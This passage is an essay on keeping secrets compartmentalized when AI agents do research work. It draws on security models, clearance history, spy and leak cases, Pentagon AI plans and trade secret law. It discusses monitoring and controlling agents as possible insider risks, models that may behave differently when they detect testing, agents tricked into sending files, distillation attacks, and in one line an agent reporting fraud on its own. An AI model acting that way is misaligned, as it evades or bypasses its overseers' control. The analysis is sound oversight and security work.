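A more flexible form of separation comes from finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a rule under which what an analyst may read depends on what she has already read. At first she may open any client's files. Once she opens one oil company's files, the system denies her those of every competitor, though she may still read a bank's. Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model can't represent this policy properly, because it keeps no record of past reading and someone has to assign the permitted combinations in advance. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) returned to the problem using lattice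 labels.

An AI company could treat A and B like rival oil companies and let each instance read either one, but not both. Brewer and Nash prove that covering every client takes at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest group of competitors. Covering five rival carmakers therefore takes five analysts, which is expensive for a bank but costs an AI company little, because it can start five instances in seconds.

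Copying also creates a loophole, because a researcher could send one instance to A and another to B and read both answers herself. Brewer and Nash saw an equivalent problem with ordinary programs and insisted that the rule apply to the human user, not to each combination of user and program. They also restricted writing, because an analyst might copy an oil company's figures into a bank's file, where a colleague who advises a rival oil company could read them. Their rule lets an analyst write to a client's files only if she can read no other client's confidential files, so once she has read two clients' files, she can't write to either.

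The remedy for an assistant that opens the recipe on Dr. Chen's behalf is to check access against Dr. Chen's rights. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, from the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using.

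Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Dr. Chen's request would come with tokens for the files she may open, and the assistant would have no standing access. A company could instead limit the assistant, for each request, to the permissions it shares with the user, much as ADEPT-50 did with users and terminals. With either method, Dr. Chen can't get advice that depends on the recipe. Both methods also fail if the assistant worked for the training team earlier and kept its notes, because it no longer needs to open the recipe. So the company also has to keep a separate memory for each set of labels.

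Review before release is the only remedy that removes a label from information without discarding the information. Bell allowed for it by exempting trusted programs from the rule against writing to files with a lower classification, once someone had shown that the programs would not mix secret material into public files. Nobody can show that for a language model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as untrusted however well it behaves. The reviewer therefore has to be a person or a simple program outside the model. Brewer and Nash similarly let disguised client data circulate freely, but they assumed that the disguise works.

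Human review is slow. If 200 agents each submit ten notes a day and each note takes three minutes to check, the company needs 100 hours of review a day, or more than 12 full-time staff. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls reviewing each output impractical when agents work in parallel and share context. Only very short answers, like the single bit from Hanson's box, would be quick to check.

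The last remedy is to delete the context, so that the next instance starts with no labels. Denning wrote that the usual way to stop a service program from leaking a customer's secrets was to let it retain nothing after the job. She preferred to let it keep whatever wasn't confidential, but a company using a language model can't tell which notes those are without a review. Deleting everything keeps the agent from learning from one job to the next, and it doesn't change weights already trained on the transcripts. It is also hard to do completely. ADEPT-50 overwrote each page of working memory before giving it to another program, but its disks were too large to wipe, so it left old data on them and relied on blocking access. Any logs of the agents' work need the same labels as the contexts they record.

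### The same rule for people

A researcher who has worked in both compartments has the same problem as the shared memory. She carries the label {A, B} for as long as she remembers what she read, so the strict rule would bar her from writing memos for colleagues cleared only for B. Nobody can enforce that rule on a person. Bell and LaPadula limited their guarantee to what happens inside the computer, and outside it an organization has to rely on her judgment about what to leave out.

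An agent reads and writes only through software, so a company can apply the rule to every file and message, as prototypes such as *Flowsh* (2026), *SPA* (2026) and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) do in different ways. But an agent under the strict rule will often be less useful than an employee with the same access, because the employee can read both compartments and still write a harmless memo for one of them. The company will be tempted to let the agent decide what to leave out, as the employee does, which would make the separation between compartments depend on the model's judgment.

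## What the record of security clearances shows

The US government has relied for decades on employees' judgment about what not to reveal. It investigates people before showing them secrets, and even then it shows each person only some of them. About four million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2017, and the known failures go back to the 1940s, so the record is much longer than any AI company's. The system's designers could assume several things about human workers that aren't true of AI agents.

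### From application to debriefing

A clearance begins with a job that requires one. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the answers against records and interview people who know the candidate. An adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money trouble, alcohol and past mishandling of protected information. Heavy debts don't automatically rule someone out, because the adjudicator has to judge the whole person.

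A favorable clearance decision doesn't by itself give a person access to classified information. *Executive Order 13526* (2009, text from the Information Security Oversight Office), which contains the central rules on classified information, sets three conditions for access. An agency must have found the person eligible, and the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. The agreement still binds people after they leave their jobs. Officials decide need-to-know separately, so a Top Secret clearance doesn't give anyone the right to read everything marked Top Secret.

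Officials restrict access to some secrets further by putting them in compartments. Under the order, only a few senior officials may create a "special access program," and generally only after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal eligibility criteria are not enough. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review each program every year. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can deny access to everyone at the government's oversight office except its director. Intelligence agencies use a similar system for what they call sensitive compartmented information, which people read in secure rooms after leaving their phones outside.

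Investigators used to repeat the background check every five or ten years. Automated systems now search criminal, financial and other records continuously. When someone leaves, a security officer closes the accounts, collects the badge and reminds the person of the agreement. The order forbids departing employees to take classified information with them. An agency can enforce this for papers and files, but it has to rely on the agreement for what people remember.

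The order also covers information that becomes secret only when combined. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't, and if that connection meets the usual standards for classification. For example, a delivery schedule, a staff list and a map might each be harmless, but together they could show where a secret project is. The label rules in the last section don't cover this case, because combining unlabeled items gives an unlabeled result.

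A fast reader makes such combinations more likely. A hundred documents form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 documents form about 50 million. No analyst could compare them all, but a large group of agents might compare many of them. Outsiders can do the same with whatever a government releases. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, raised this "aggregate" effect in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). He worried that AI tools could speed up declassification, and that an adversary could then infer something sensitive from the released pieces.

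### Los Alamos

The physicist Klaus Fuchs leaked atomic secrets that his job required him to know. He came to the United States in late 1943 with the British team on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had divided it so that most workers knew only their own part. In 1944, Fuchs joined the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and worked on implosion, the method used to detonate plutonium. He passed the implosion design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in August 1949, followed it closely.

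Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year prison sentence. American officials had relied on Britain's assurances about Fuchs, a former member of the German Communist Party. Britain later adopted "positive vetting," in which investigators look into a candidate's life instead of only checking existing files for anything damaging.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union, but he knew mainly about the parts his workshop made. Scientists later described the sketches he passed on as crude. Compartments probably limited what he could reveal, although he also understood far less of the physics than Fuchs.

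Groves's divisions also slowed some of the work. He disliked the weekly colloquium where the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss the whole project. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that the soldiers who ran the punched-card calculating machines were outside that circle and had no idea what their numbers were for. By his account, they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began to invent better methods and finished nine problems in the next three months.

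That is nine times the earlier rate, but Feynman told the story decades later, and the group would have improved with practice anyway. Feynman also recalled a more dangerous case at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant. Nobody had told the workers what the material was for, and they were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The plant became safer only after the Army let the scientists explain the danger.

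An AI agent that sees only a summary of a training recipe is in a similar position to the soldiers.

### From sharing to leaking

The 9/11 Commission found that the government had missed chances to disrupt the plot behind the September 11, 2001, attacks because officials had not shared information. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Officials put the two men on a watch list only in late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In its 2004 report, the Commission pointed out that officials could be punished for sharing too much but gained little by sharing more, and it called for a culture of "need-to-share."

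Agencies put more information on shared networks. The State Department made diplomatic cables available on the Defense Department's network for information up to the Secret level. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, worked on threats in one part of the country but could use the network to open cables from embassies all over the world. Manning copied about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified documents without authorization.

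The State Department then disconnected its cable database from the military network, and the Defense Department restricted copying to removable media. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programs for detecting insider threats. It also created a national task force to write standards for those programs. The 2012 standards include monitoring what users do on classified networks. They define an insider threat as harm that someone does through authorized access "wittingly or unwittingly," as quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the research organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network.

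Edward Snowden administered computer systems as a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA). Administrators have to be able to move files, even ones they have no reason to read. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had removed 1.5 million documents, which would take more than 12 years of ordinary workdays to read at one minute each. He gave some of them to journalists in 2013. Officials told Reuters that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at his site in Hawaii.

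The NSA responded by requiring two people for some sensitive administrative work. Its director also said the agency would cut about 90 percent of its system administrators and automate their work. AI companies may well automate research work for the same reason, since software doesn't talk to reporters on its own. But software that does administrators' work has their permissions, and anyone who takes control of it gets those permissions too.

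Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member, maintained communications equipment at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He needed a Top Secret clearance because the equipment carried secret material, but his job didn't require reading reports on the war in Ukraine. He posted such reports in an online chat group, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but had not fully reported it. The Defense Department later ordered tighter control of secure rooms, including ways to detect phones, and planned a central office for insider threats.

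These measures didn't end such leaks. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst with access to compartmented information, pleaded guilty to passing on Top Secret material that appeared on social media in October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*.

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all had valid clearances. The failure was in the need-to-know decision, because anyone who could log in to a system could open far more than their job required. An AI assistant with broad permissions has the same weakness, and a company can fix much of it by narrowing those permissions.

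Narrower permissions would have done less to stop Fuchs or two other spies whom Pistillo and colleagues mention. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, had access to counterintelligence files, and Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, knew the identities of covert US agents. Both needed very sensitive information to do their jobs. An AI agent that coordinates research across an entire company would also need such information.

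### How rare spies are

Katherine Herbig's 2008 study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center covers 173 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2007, which is fewer than three a year. In a population of four million, that is about 0.7 known spies per million people per year. The earlier illustrative calculation used a 0.5 percent yearly chance of each employee being compromised, or 5,000 per million, which is roughly 7,000 times as high.

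This gap doesn't make the 0.5 percent figure absurd, because that figure includes stolen passwords and careless mistakes. The study leaves those out, along with most leaks to the press. More importantly, it counts only people who were caught and whose cases became public. Hanssen began spying in 1979 and was not caught until 2001, so a study done before then would have missed one of the most damaging spies in FBI history. Nobody knows how many spies escaped, but if ten did for each one in the study, the rate would still be only about 8 per million.

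Clearance holders are also an unusual group, because investigators had already screened out some risky candidates and the rest knew that they could go to prison. AI companies can't assume the same rate for staff who have only been through ordinary hiring. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the field's priorities.

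Herbig found that motives for spying had changed. Money had been important during much of the Cold War, but among those who began spying after 1990, divided loyalties were more common and 80 percent received no payment. About two-thirds had volunteered. Thirty-seven percent had no clearance that gave them access to classified information, so they were not then subject to a clearance decision.

In a case described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Leakers May Be Worse Than Spies, Gov't Says*, government lawyers argued that leakers may do more harm than spies because a spy usually informs one foreign government, while a leak on the internet informs them all. The lawyers had a reason to stress the damage, since they were trying to keep a prosecution going, but their point also applies to research methods. A rival that steals a training recipe has reason to keep it from everyone else,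 whereas a public post gives it to every competitor.

### The same controls on an AI agent

Clearances rely on several facts about people that are usually too obvious to mention:

| Fact about a human worker | Controls that rely on it | What changes with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| One body | Guarded rooms, badges, the limits of one person's reading speed | Hundreds of instances can read at once from any connected machine |
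| One memory | A clearance that belongs to one person | Each instance has its own context, but shared notes or training can combine them |
| A life history | Background investigation and continuous vetting | The model has no debts or relatives, so the company has to test its behavior |
| A career to lose | The nondisclosure agreement and the threat of prison | Penalties reach only the people who build or run the agent |
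| A head nobody can search or wipe | Debriefing and a lifelong duty of secrecy | The company can read and delete contexts and notes, but not a single fact in the weights |

Of the three conditions in Executive Order 13526, only need-to-know applies to agents almost unchanged. An agent can't meaningfully sign a nondisclosure agreement, and officials wrote the eligibility rules for people. Pistillo and colleagues found the same problem in insider-risk rules, most of which refer to "a person" or define insiders as "personnel."

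Need-to-know becomes easier to apply to AI agents. Officials can't reconsider an analyst's access for every task, so they tend to give her whatever she might need over the next year. An agent often begins with a written task, so software can give it only the files that task requires and remove access when it finishes. A new instance can then do the next task without having seen those files. This would have stopped a worker in Teixeira's job from browsing reports about Ukraine. It helps less with open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which files will matter.

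Background investigators use past conduct to predict future conduct. A company can study a model much more directly, by putting it through thousands of staged situations, and the results apply to every copy with the same weights. They apply less well once a copy has read an attacker's text, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the weights. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that bad behavior in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave that way in use. Good behavior in tests doesn't guarantee good behavior in use either, particularly if the model can tell it is being tested.

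Deterrence is harder to replace. It didn't stop Manning or Snowden, but it presumably stops many others, and nobody can threaten a model with 14 years in prison. Holding a person responsible for each agent gives that person a reason to set its permissions carefully, but it doesn't make the agent more cautious when somebody tries to trick it into sending a file.

A company can monitor AI agents much more completely than people. Software on a classified network can record that an employee opened a document, but not what she remembered or told a friend at dinner. With an agent, the company can log every word it reads or writes. The compilation rule suggests that such a log may need stricter protection than any of its sources, because a record of everything that 200 agents have read may reveal connections that no single document does.

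Deleting an AI agent's records can prevent later leaks in a way that debriefing an employee cannot. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a former Army employee with giving classified information to a journalist. *FBI Arrests Ex-Army Employee Over Alleged Leak to Journalist* (Harney, 2026) reports that the employee worked for the military from 2010 to 2016 and communicated with the journalist between 2022 and 2025. The employee had been indicted but not convicted when the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026) described the case. If the allegations are true, the employee could still disclose secrets at least six years after leaving the job. A company that erases an agent's context, notes and logs on the last day of a project leaves nothing to disclose years later, provided that nobody has copied them or trained a model on them.

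An administrator can revoke an agent's access in seconds by disabling its account, but doing without the agent may take much longer. In early 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use its models. More than six months later, a senior official said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other vendors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A source close to the defense software company Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models is simple, but the magazine added that the hardest part is reworking everything built around the old one.

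The delay came from a contract dispute, and an agency that discovered a dangerous flaw might switch the model off and accept the disruption. But that disruption grows as more work depends on one model. A government can suspend one analyst and keep the others working, while a flaw in a model may force it to suspend every copy at once.

### AI models on classified data

Defense agencies already have to make these decisions. The Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported agreements in May that cover classified systems. In June, a presidential memo pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster while guarding the most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

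They preserve need-to-know mainly by keeping secrets out of the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. She asks an assistant how many warships the US Navy has in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library of documents she is allowed to read, passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on secure servers, and returns an answer. It can't answer a question about informants in China, because neither her library nor the model's training data contains reports about them. Such systems often delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

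Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every assistant had access to all of an agency's secrets, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Raymond now runs a company that prepares files for these libraries, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who now works at a research institute, described much the same dilemma: an assistant can't do its job without more information than it should have.

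Separate libraries work only if the documents are sorted correctly. According to the October 2026 Pentagon memo that Lawrence describes, current procedures produce wrong classifications and slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes." The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. It plans to start a small trial of AI tools to help classify information within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system would become the single reference for the department's original classification decisions. Wallin thought that automation could reduce both overprotection and underprotection, but warned that it could also make mistakes faster. A mislabeled report would end up in the wrong library, where every connected assistant could use it.

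Pistillo and colleagues report that agents created by military staff may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. An agent could use only unclassified files it has permission to read and still produce a summary that officials would have to classify. This is called the compilation problem. Checking the user's access to each file wouldn't catch it, so somebody would have to review the summary.

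The Pentagon has also discussed putting classified information into the weights. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on such information. Until then, the models could read classified data but not learn from it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would take place in accredited data centers, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

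Training on classified data could make surveillance reports and battlefield assessments part of the model itself, according to a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw little danger of the information reaching the public, since only the military would use models trained on it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports a concern that if the whole department shares one model, people could get answers based on information they have no clearance to see.

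The department could avoid this by training separate models, but the number grows quickly. With ten compartments and staff cleared for three each, there are 120 possible combinations. To give everyone a model that has learned all they may know and nothing else, the department would have to train one for each combination that somebody holds, and another whenever a new combination appeared. Separate libraries avoid this extra training because software can combine the ones an analyst is cleared for when she asks a question.

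## What trade secret law asks of a company whose researchers are software

A company that wants a court to act on the theft of a training recipe has to show that the recipe qualified as a trade secret when it was taken. No official designates it as secret in advance, as happens with classified documents. Whether it qualifies depends partly on the company's own precautions, so letting agents read everything could weaken the company's legal position as well as its security.

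The main US statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court. It shares its definitions with an older law that makes stealing trade secrets a crime. In the official text on GovInfo, the definition of a trade secret covers technical and scientific information of every kind, "whether or how stored." A recipe can therefore be a trade secret whether it is kept in a notebook, an agent's memory file or, presumably, a model's weights.

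Trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. The secrecy of a recipe that saves $20 million on a training run is worth money if no rival knows the recipe, but a recipe already described in a published paper is not a trade secret, however strict the owner's compartments are.

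The owner must then prove misappropriation. This means that someone acquired the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent in similar circumstances. Under the U.S. Code (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breaking a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to break one. They don't include reverse engineering, independent derivation or any other lawful way of getting the secret. So unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret can't stop a rival who invents the same thing independently.

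The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has almost the same definition of a secret. It also permits independent discovery and lets people study or take apart a product that is on the public market or lawfully in their possession. But its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, allow contracts to restrict reverse engineering. Its general test is whether conduct fits "honest commercial practices," which gives a European court more discretion to object to a clever method of extraction.

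### Knowledge that leaves in someone's head

The law treats what employees remember as partly theirs. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, explains that trade secrets can include facts an employee has memorized, but not her personal skills and talents. If Dr. Chen leaves for a competitor, she may take her feel for when a data mix looks wrong, but not the proportions in the secret recipe.

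Courts distinguish trade secrets from an employee's general skill partly so that people can go on earning a living. That reason doesn't apply to a model. If a company trains its research know-how into a model's weights, it could claim the whole file as a secret, including what would count as general skill in a person. This gives the company a stronger claim to know-how that used to leave with its staff.

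The usual tools for controlling human memory work less neatly:

- **Nondisclosure agreements.** An employee who signs one takes on a duty of secrecy, and anyone who persuades her to break it uses improper means. A model can't owe such a duty, so the company has to bind the people who run it, including any outside vendor. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, describe a claim that failed because the agreement between the parties no longer limited what the defendant could do with the information. A vendor's duty should therefore last at least as long as its copies of the company's prompts.
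- **Exit interviews.** Like a debriefing, an exit interview reminds a departing employee that she still owes secrecy, which makes it harder for her to plead ignorance later. Stradling's *The Data Defense Dilemma*, a law firm's advice, adds that the company should revoke her keys to AI services at once. It should also find any agents still running under her account.
- **Noncompetes.** California voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationally in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the agency later dropped its appeal. None of this limits what a company may do with a model, which it can keep on one server for good or erase.

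Some employers have asked courts to keep former employees out of similar jobs even though the employees never signed a noncompete. These employers rely on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which holds that a person in a sufficiently similar job can't help using the old employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months. The judges thought he would rely on PepsiCo's plans for competing drinks unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information."

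A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also limits it by barring injunctions that stop someone from taking a job. A judge may set conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows.

Unlike the PepsiCo manager, an AI researcher can start a new task without the secrets from its last one, if it runs as a fresh instance with no notes from that task. Once a secret is in the model's weights, though, the inevitable disclosure doctrine fits the model better than it ever fitted a person, because nobody can reliably instruct the model not to use one fact. A court might then order the company to stop using that version or to delete it. The Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar remedy in a consumer protection case in 2021, when it made the photo app company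 Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

If a company trains a model on its AI researchers' transcripts and then sells access to the model or publishes its weights, customers may be able to extract what the model learned. The company could then lose trade secret protection for that information, and it would have no thief to sue because it released the model itself.

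The statute separately protects whistleblowers by giving an "individual" immunity from trade secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers have to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they didn't tell. The immunity covers disclosure but doesn't excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means," a limit that is hard to apply when access is indirect. Suppose Dr. Chen asks an assistant about a safety test, and it shows her a file containing evidence of fraud from a compartment she can't open. She didn't break into anything, but the company could argue that she had no authority to see the file, and the statute doesn't resolve whether the limit applies to her.

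An agent that reported the fraud on its own wouldn't need immunity, because nobody can sue it. A confidential message to a regulator probably wouldn't end the file's legal protection, but a public post could once competitors had read it.

### Stolen files and missing proof

The clearest recent case involved an ordinary employee with ordinary access. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. According to the indictment, Ding avoided detection for a time by pasting text from company files into a notes app and converting the notes to PDFs. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury convicted Ding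 in January 2026, after deliberating for three hours, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, all the counts he faced. Each espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, and each theft count carries a maximum of 10.

The jurors convicted on the theft counts, which required them to accept that Google had taken reasonable measures. One engineer had been copying its files for almost a year, so precautions can evidently satisfy the law even when they fail.

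*Waymo v. Uber* is the best-known older case. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before leaving in 2016 to found a startup, which Uber soon bought. In 2017, a judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski from working on lidar, the laser sensors at issue. The companies settled in February 2018, after four days of trial, for Uber shares worth about $245 million, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, then a presidential pardon.

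Elon Musk's company xAI has sued both a former employee and a rival company, OpenAI. In August 2025, it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom it accused of taking files about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. Li has denied wrongdoing (Konduparty, 2026). The FBI was also investigating. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, explained that answering xAI's questions could help prosecutors, while silence could count against Li in the civil case.

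Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI itself in February 2026 because the complaint described eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI. xAI filed a revised complaint, which Lin dismissed in June without allowing another attempt. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to discuss past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

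These cases resolve only a few of the questions that agents raise. Most trade secret disputes settle, as Waymo's did, and those that reach a verdict tend to involve copied files, because copying leaves evidence. They offer much less guidance on knowledge that people carried in their heads, and no court in these cases decided what happens when software holds the knowledge.

The *OpenAI* dismissals show how much depends on proof of what a company knew. Agents could make that proof easier to find. A new hire who tells a colleague a former employer's recipe over lunch leaves no record, but if she types it into the notes that research agents share, the notes will show who wrote it and when. The agents may then use the recipe in dozens of experiments before anyone asks where it came from. The law usually treats an employee's knowledge as her employer's. It's unclear whether it would treat the contents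 of an agent's context the same way, but the logs could show which people read the agent's reports.

A company can reduce this record by deleting each agent's context when a task ends. But once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, US courts require it to preserve relevant evidence, and routinely erasing everything becomes a liability. The company may also need the record to prove its innocence or to show what a thief took.

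### Does universal access weaken the claim?

Suppose a company has 200 employees and a training recipe that only 20 of them are allowed to open. It then gives an AI assistant access to every repository and lets all 200 ask it anything. A former employee takes the recipe to a competitor, and the company sues. The defense lawyer gets the assistant's logs and shows that 140 people who weren't allowed to open the recipe had received parts of it in the assistant's answers.

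The lawyer would have several good arguments. Courts have long treated limits on access as evidence of reasonable measures. Brooks Kushman's *Protecting Your Best Kept Secrets* summarizes *Pliteq v. Mostafa*, in which a company kept its secrets entirely on cloud systems. The court found its measures reasonable because it also limited access, ran regular audits and used keycards. Here, the company decided that only 20 people needed the recipe, then installed an assistant that did not enforce that limit. The company would also struggle to argue that a control was impractical if the assistant's vendor offered one and the company turned it off.

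Law firms already tell clients to expect this argument. Baker Donelson's *The Invisible Insider* recommends that only employees with a documented need be able to query trade secrets through an agent, and that the system itself enforce this limit because a written policy isn't enough. Quinn Emanuel's *Preventing, Detecting and Litigating Trade Secret Theft in the Age of AI* warns that a company's AI tool can help a thief find files they could not have found by hand. It suggests limiting queries by role, but notes that such limits need constant upkeep as jobs change and may not be possible on every platform. Law firms earn money from caution, so their advice probably sets a higher standard than a court would require.

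The company would have good replies. Its recipe never left its own servers. All 200 employees had signed nondisclosure agreements, so every person who saw the recipe had a duty to keep it secret. Search indexes and backup systems have read whole company networks for decades, and nobody thinks a backup discloses a secret. The assistant's logs may even give the company better oversight than it had when people emailed documents to each other.

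The company could also rely on *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 appeals court decision about drawings of printing press parts. Rockwell had given copies to many outside suppliers and often failed to get them back. The trial judge thought this so careless that the drawings couldn't be trade secrets. The appeals court reversed and sent the case back for trial. Judge Richard Posner wrote that security costs money, directly and through lost productivity, and that the law shouldn't demand precautions that cost more than they are worth. Rockwell's engineers and suppliers needed the drawings to do their work. An AI company could argue that its research agents likewise need access to different teams' work to find connections between them.

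*Rockwell* supports access for agents that need it, but it doesn't obviously excuse giving answers to people who don't. Who can get the secret out of the assistant therefore matters more legally than how much the assistant can read. If the assistant checks each request against the user's permissions, the company has kept its compartments and should have little trouble. If it answers any employee in full, the company has in effect widened the access list to 200, which may still be reasonable for people under contract but loses the company one of its best pieces of evidence. If contractors or customers can query it too, and some have signed nothing, the claim becomes much weaker. None of the cases described here settles whether answering every employee in full is reasonable, and a jury would probably decide that on details such as the value of the recipe and what similar companies do.

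In *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, Collings (2026) sees a growing body of law suggesting that people who put confidential information into public AI tools may undermine their trade secret claims. The law firm Troutman (2026) describes a case in which a claimant failed to meet the secrecy requirement because of using an OpenAI tool. These decisions concern disclosure to an outside company, so they don't show that an AI developer loses protection by letting its own model read its files. They matter more to a startup whose agents run on a rival's model.

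The standard could also rise. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a possible arms race in which better AI tools make more information easy to discover and owners must keep adding protection. It warns that companies could overspend on security at the expense of the research they are trying to protect. For an AI company, much of the burden would be slower work by its agents.

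### Distillation through the front door

A competitor doesn't need a company's files if it can learn enough from the public answers of the company's model. This method, called distillation, is normal engineering when one company owns both models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses "distillation attacks" to mean large, covert campaigns run without the developer's permission, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. This is Anthropic's description of its competitors. Each side can find support in the statute, which lists "misrepresentation" as an improper means but excludes "reverse engineering."

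The distiller would first point to the public interface, where it asked questions and received answers, which is what the developer sells. In 1974 the US Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backward to find out how it was made, and called that fair. A customer usually has no duty to keep the answers secret. Terms of service may forbid using the answers to train a competing model, but breaking them is a breach of contract, which isn't automatically improper means. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California dismissed a trade secret claim against a company that had allegedly reverse engineered software in violation of its license, because California law doesn't treat reverse engineering alone as improper.

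The distiller could also dispute that it took a secret. It never had the weights, its own model has different ones, and it may know no more about the original training recipe than before. It gained the ability to produce similar answers, and the developer shows that ability to every customer.

The developer's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up individual life insurance quotes free on a website but kept the underlying database secret. A hacker working for its competitors used a bot to request quotes for every combination of personal details in two postal codes, and collected more than 43 million in four days. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that the collection could be a trade secret even if no single quote was. The judges thought that a person who looked up quotes by hand would hardly ever be using improper means, but that using a bot to take more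 quotes than any human could collect might be improper. They sent the case back to the trial court, which ruled for Compulife on the trade secret claims, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 2024.

The judges compared the bot to the plane in an older case, *duPont v. Christopher* (1970). Photographers had flown over an unfinished chemical plant and taken pictures from which an expert might have worked out a secret process. The flight broke no law, but the court still called it improper because DuPont couldn't reasonably have been expected to put a roof over the whole construction site.

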